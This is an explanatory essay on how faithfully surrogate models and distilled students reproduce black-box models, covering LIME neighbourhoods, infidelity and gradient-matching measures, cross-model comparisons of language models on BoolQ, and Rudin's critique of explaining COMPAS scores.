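Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, gave students the same architecture and starting weights as their teachers. Control models started from the same weights but learned without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the students disagreed with one teacher on 15.1% of test images and the controls on 15.3%, so distillation had barely increased agreement with the teacher. When the teacher had learned from randomly distorted photographs, the students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images and the controls on 19.6%. In that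 case, distillation raised agreement by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher misclassified, far more than on those it classified correctly.

Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety problem, because students inherit the teacher's mistakes. When the student is meant to explain the teacher, shared mistakes are a good sign. They are better evidence of imitation than shared right answers, which both models could have learned from the data. Part of the asymmetry probably arises because the controls already agreed with the teacher on many of the images it got right, so agreement had less room to rise there.

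An analyst can run the same control on a readable surrogate by retraining the black box from a different random start, fitting a second surrogate to the new version, and measuring how far both surrogates are from the original black box. If the forward KL is 0.060 for the first and 0.062 for the second, the first surrogate contains almost nothing specific to the original, though it could still be a correct account of what both versions learned. If retraining is impossible, the analyst can use a surrogate of the same type fitted to the true labels as a rougher control.

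### When a student could match its teacher but doesn't

A large gap doesn't always mean the surrogate family is too small. Stanton and colleagues showed this by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy had to exist. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test cases when both were small networks for handwritten digits and there were enough images, but much less often when they were larger networks on CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students with the same architecture as their teachers never fully agreed with them.

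The student failed to match its teacher even on the images used for distillation. In one experiment, it agreed with the teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement, which shows that the architecture allowed a close copy that gradient descent had failed to find.

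Failure to find the best fit is less of a problem for interpretable surrogates. Forward KL is convex for a logistic regression, so the gap that remains after convergence comes from the limits of the surrogate family. Standard tree algorithms choose one split at a time and can miss the best tree, so a tree's gap may overstate the limits of its family.

### The same answers for different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that give similar answers also rely on the same parts of the input. They compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. Their surrogate is an existing open model that researchers study in place of a closed one, rather than a model fitted to the closed one's outputs.

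One study recorded every model's log-odds of "true" over "false" for each of 3,270 prompts, then measured how much the log-odds changed when one sentence at a time was deleted. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of deletions. The median for deletion effects fell to 0.168 when single words were deleted instead of sentences.

Much of the agreement between the models' predictions came from both models separating true statements from false ones. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the log-odds was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions whose answer was "true" and 0.35 among the rest. For example, suppose each of two models has log-odds of 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, plus random variation with a variance of 1 that is independent between the models. Within either class, the two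 models' log-odds are uncorrelated. If the classes are equally frequent, the covariance over all questions is 4 and each model's variance is 5, which gives a squared correlation of $(4/5)^2=0.64$. The effect of a deletion is a difference between two log-odds from the same prompt, so the class average cancels.

This weakens the contrast between 0.718 and 0.451. Within each class, the median squared correlations were close to each other:

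| Questions | Predictions | Effects of deleting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows reverse the order, but they include only questions on which both models' log-odds have the correct sign. This restriction narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself lowers their correlation. The safest reading is that the models agree moderately on both predictions and reasons, and that a correlation over all questions overstates how well their predictions agree.

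Squared correlation also differs from KL in ignoring the scale and sign of the relationship between two models' log-odds. If the second model's log-odds are always half the first's, the squared correlation is 1, but when the first model gives a probability of 0.9, the second gives 0.75, and the forward KL is 0.072. The squared correlation would also be 1 if the second model's log-odds were the exact negative of the first's, which would reverse every decision. Chlenski and colleagues had a reason to ignore scale, since log-odds exceeded 30 in size for GPT-4.1 but stayed below 10 for Llama-8B. Their results therefore show disagreement that no single rescaling could remove, but not how well two models agree on reasons when the KL between them is small.

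Similar internals did not guarantee a correct explanation either. The models distributed their attention over the sentences in much the same way, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another's deletion effects.

The average also hides prompts on which an open model is a good guide. In a closer study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right on 82% of prompts in the third where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, and on 47% of the rest. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not improve accuracy.

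How much of this problem remains for a fitted surrogate depends on the inputs used to fit it. LIME fits its surrogate to the black box's outputs on variations of an input with words deleted, so a close fit means the surrogate reproduces the effects of those deletions. A global surrogate fitted only to complete inputs doesn't have this constraint, so it can use one feature where the black box uses another that is correlated with it. Similarly, the sparse autoencoders reproduced a language model's outputs through different later activations.

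Matching outputs does pass on some of the teacher's reasons. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite evidence that heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction resemble the teacher's more closely for distilled students than for independently trained networks. They also made this an explicit goal by adding a second term to the KL loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(E_T,E_S)\big)$$

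where $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and the student's heat maps for the class that the teacher predicts. With only 50 images per class, agreement on ImageNet rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With all the images it rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. Comparing reasons therefore helped most when there were too few inputs for outputs alone to determine the student. In another test, the teacher had learned to classify birds while ignoring the background, but the background still gave the answer away in the student's training images. Students trained with the extra term did better when the test images reversed that association.

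*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* found that student language models with accurate answers did not always follow the teacher's written reasoning steps. It measured this by how many word sequences the student's and teacher's texts shared, so a student that made the same argument in other words would also have scored badly.

### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data

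A surrogate can match its model closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh fits the best linear surrogate, by squared error, to a network that predicts a number, and calls the surrogate's $R^2$ on the network's predictions the linearity score. On data about medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, an ordinary linear regression fitted to those costs accounted for 78%, and the surrogate accounted for only 67%.

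The network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than linear regression did. A surrogate that misses 8% of the variation in the network's predictions can therefore lose that entire advantage.

The surrogate's much worse performance than ordinary regression is harder to explain. Least squares is linear in its targets, so if all three models were scored on the data used for fitting, the two linear formulas would differ only by the least-squares fit to the network's errors. The reported scores would then imply that this fit accounts for $0.11/0.13$, or about 85%, of the network's squared error. Either the network was badly fitted, or differences between the fitting and test data explain part of the result.

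Eshbaugh's second example compares a network and its surrogate on different inputs. He trained the network on California house prices using the middle 80% of areas by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%. Yet the surrogate predicted real prices worse than the network in the middle range, where its typical error was 0.199 larger, and better in the top 10%, where its typical error was 0.086 smaller. It did better there because the network's own error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927.

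All of this is acceptable in a surrogate meant to describe the network, but it becomes a fault when a reader takes the surrogate's weight for smoking as an estimate of how much smoking adds to medical costs.

### Fidelity on inputs that never occur

LIME compares the two models on artificial variations of an input, which can be unlike anything the black box will receive in use. Rahnama and Boström (2019) checked this in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, using newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. For each of 717 posts, they compared LIME's variations with the most similar real posts in the training data, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test detected a difference for 57% of posts with two real neighbours, and for every post with 20 or more. The black box's outputs on the two samples also differed for 33%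 of posts with two neighbours and 72% with 20.

Larger samples make such a test more sensitive, so the rise to 100% shows that a difference nearly always exists, but not that it is large. The parallel result for photographs is weaker because it comes from comparing variations of one image with random images of the same predicted class, which would look different from those variations in any case.

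The difference matters because training does little to determine how a black box behaves on unrealistic inputs. In an extreme case, a model could follow one rule on real posts and another on posts with half the words missing. A surrogate fitted to LIME's variations could have zero error yet describe only the second rule.

Rahnama and Boström suggest drawing the inputs from real cases near the one of interest. But if two words always occur together in real posts, separating their effects requires an artificial input, such as a post with one of the words deleted. Other methods generate artificial variations but try to keep them plausible. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) lists several, including one that accounts for the dependence between features and one that uses a generative model.

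Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much a fidelity score depends on neighbourhood size. They used LIME to explain a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, on a wine dataset with 13 features. As they widened the neighbourhood from 0.1 to 4, the surrogate's typical error rose from 0.009 to 0.848. At LIME's default width, about 2.7 for these data, the error was 0.652.

Those larger errors are worse than they look, because a surrogate that answers 0.5 to every input can never be off by more than 0.5 on a probability. Least squares would not do worse than that constant on the inputs used to fit it, so the scoring inputs must have differed a good deal from those that shaped the fit. Shrestha and colleagues scored every method on points drawn directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws points from a wider region and reweights them. A linear surrogate fitted to points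 drawn directly from the neighbourhood had an error of 0.303 at the default width.

A small error can be misleading because even a constant can fit a black-box model well in a tiny neighbourhood. This happened when LIME explained a random forest trained on wine data and gave every feature a weight of zero.

### Comparing changes instead of outputs

If an explanation is supposed to say what would happen when an input changes, an analyst can test that directly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposes a measure called infidelity. Let $\phi$ be the explanation's weights, $x$ the case and $I$ a random change subtracted from it:

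$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the change the explanation predicts, and the bracketed term is the actual change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the measure uses only the model's outputs at the original and changed inputs, so it can be computed for a black-box model.

An explanation can depend heavily on which changes to the input it is based on. For the earlier two-word comment, the Shapley values are 0.20 for "visit" and 0.65 for "channel!". Occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and reports the fall in the spam probability, gives 0.40 and 0.85.

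| Deleted | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "visit" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "channel!" | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.25 |

If the test deletes only single words, occlusion has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values have 0.04. If all three deletions count equally, the Shapley values do better, with 0.027 against 0.053 for occlusion.

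Infidelity is closely related to ordinary squared error. For a linear surrogate $g$ with weights $\phi$, the predicted change is $g(x)-g(x-I)$. If the surrogate matches the black box at $x$, the terms for $x$ cancel and infidelity becomes the average of $(f(x-I)-g(x-I))^2$. This is LIME's loss with the changed inputs as the locality distribution. Infidelity is therefore not an independent check on a surrogate already fitted by squared error to the same kind of changes.

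Comparing slopes is a stricter local test. Han and colleagues define a gradient-matching loss, $\lVert\nabla f(z)-\nabla g(z)\rVert^2$, which compares how fast the two models' outputs change with each feature. A linear surrogate has the same slope everywhere, so the weights that minimise this loss over the neighbourhood are the average of the black box's slopes there. An existing method, SmoothGrad, computes the same average, which approaches the gradient at $x$ as the neighbourhood shrinks.

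Close outputs don't guarantee close slopes. If the black box equals the surrogate plus $0.01\sin(1000x)$, the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the slopes differ by up to 10. A reader who cares about realistic changes in $x$ can ignore this ripple, so a large gradient gap isn't always a serious fault. Two models with identical slopes can also have outputs that differ by a constant. Gradients are useless for a decision forest, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

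### Explanation as approximation

Han and colleagues argue that explanation methods differ only in their neighbourhood and loss. If so, two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction without either being wrong.

Han and colleagues propose a test that any method should pass. If the black box already belongs to the surrogate family, the method should return the black box itself. When the black box is linear and its inputs are continuous, SmoothGrad and plain gradients pass. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a weight of 3 on a feature with the value 2 becomes 6. The 6 correctly measures how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, but it isn't the model's weight. Experiments with a linear model of life expectancy matched the theory's predictions.

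Another of their examples is a surrogate that has no error on its comparison inputs but gives a wrong explanation. Suppose the black box's output is $\sin(wx)$ and $wx$ equals $\pi$ for the input being explained. The output is zero whether the feature is on or off. A method that only switches features on and off would therefore assign this feature no effect, although a slight change in its value would change the output.

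Evaluations can have the same problem. Han and colleagues ranked features by each method, then altered the ones ranked as unimportant and measured how much a neural network's output changed. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change it was built around. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the researchers set features to zero, and the gradient methods did best when the researchers added small random changes.

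### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making serious decisions should use interpretable models from the start. A surrogate that matched its black box perfectly could replace it, and any other surrogate is wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

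The born-again trees that reproduce a whole forest support the first step, since a readable tree that does the same job makes the forest unnecessary. The 90% argument is weaker, because an analyst who can query the black box can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on the case at hand and discard the explanation if it doesn't. And although a bad summary of a model should be distrusted, it isn't evidence that the model itself is bad.

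Rudin also argues that a surrogate can agree with the black box almost everywhere and still use the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

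A small invented example shows how a linear surrogate can make this mistake. Suppose a black box scores people by the square of their number of past arrests, so that 0, 1 and 2 arrests give scores of 0, 1 and 4. The three numbers are equally common. Half of those with no arrests belong to a certain group, as do half of those with two, but nobody with one arrest does. The best linear surrogate by squared error is

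$$g=-0.5+2\times\text{arrests}+0.5\times\text{group}$$

The surrogate accounts for 94% of the variation in the scores, yet it gives weight to group membership, which the black box ignores. A straight line in the number of arrests underestimates the scores at both ends of the range, where group membership is more common, so least squares gives it weight to make up the difference. Adding the square of the number of arrests to the surrogate reduces that weight to zero.

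The analyst could expose the mistake without a better surrogate by changing only the group and comparing the outputs. The surrogate's output moves by 0.5, while the black box's stays the same. This test is the most useful reply to Rudin, but it requires querying the black box with altered inputs, which an outsider with a fixed list of past scores can't do.

Han and colleagues offer a more general defence, though not in answer to Rudin. They treat an explanation as a simplification accurate enough to predict how the black box responds to a stated set of input changes. By that standard, an imperfect surrogate isn't necessarily wrong, but ProPublica's model would still need to pass a test in which only race changes.

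Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. For making decisions, she recommends replacing the black box with an interpretable model, and she reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A court choosing a tool can do this, but a defendant or journalist examining the one already in use cannot. Rudin sees companies' profit from secrecy as a major obstacle that only policy can remove.
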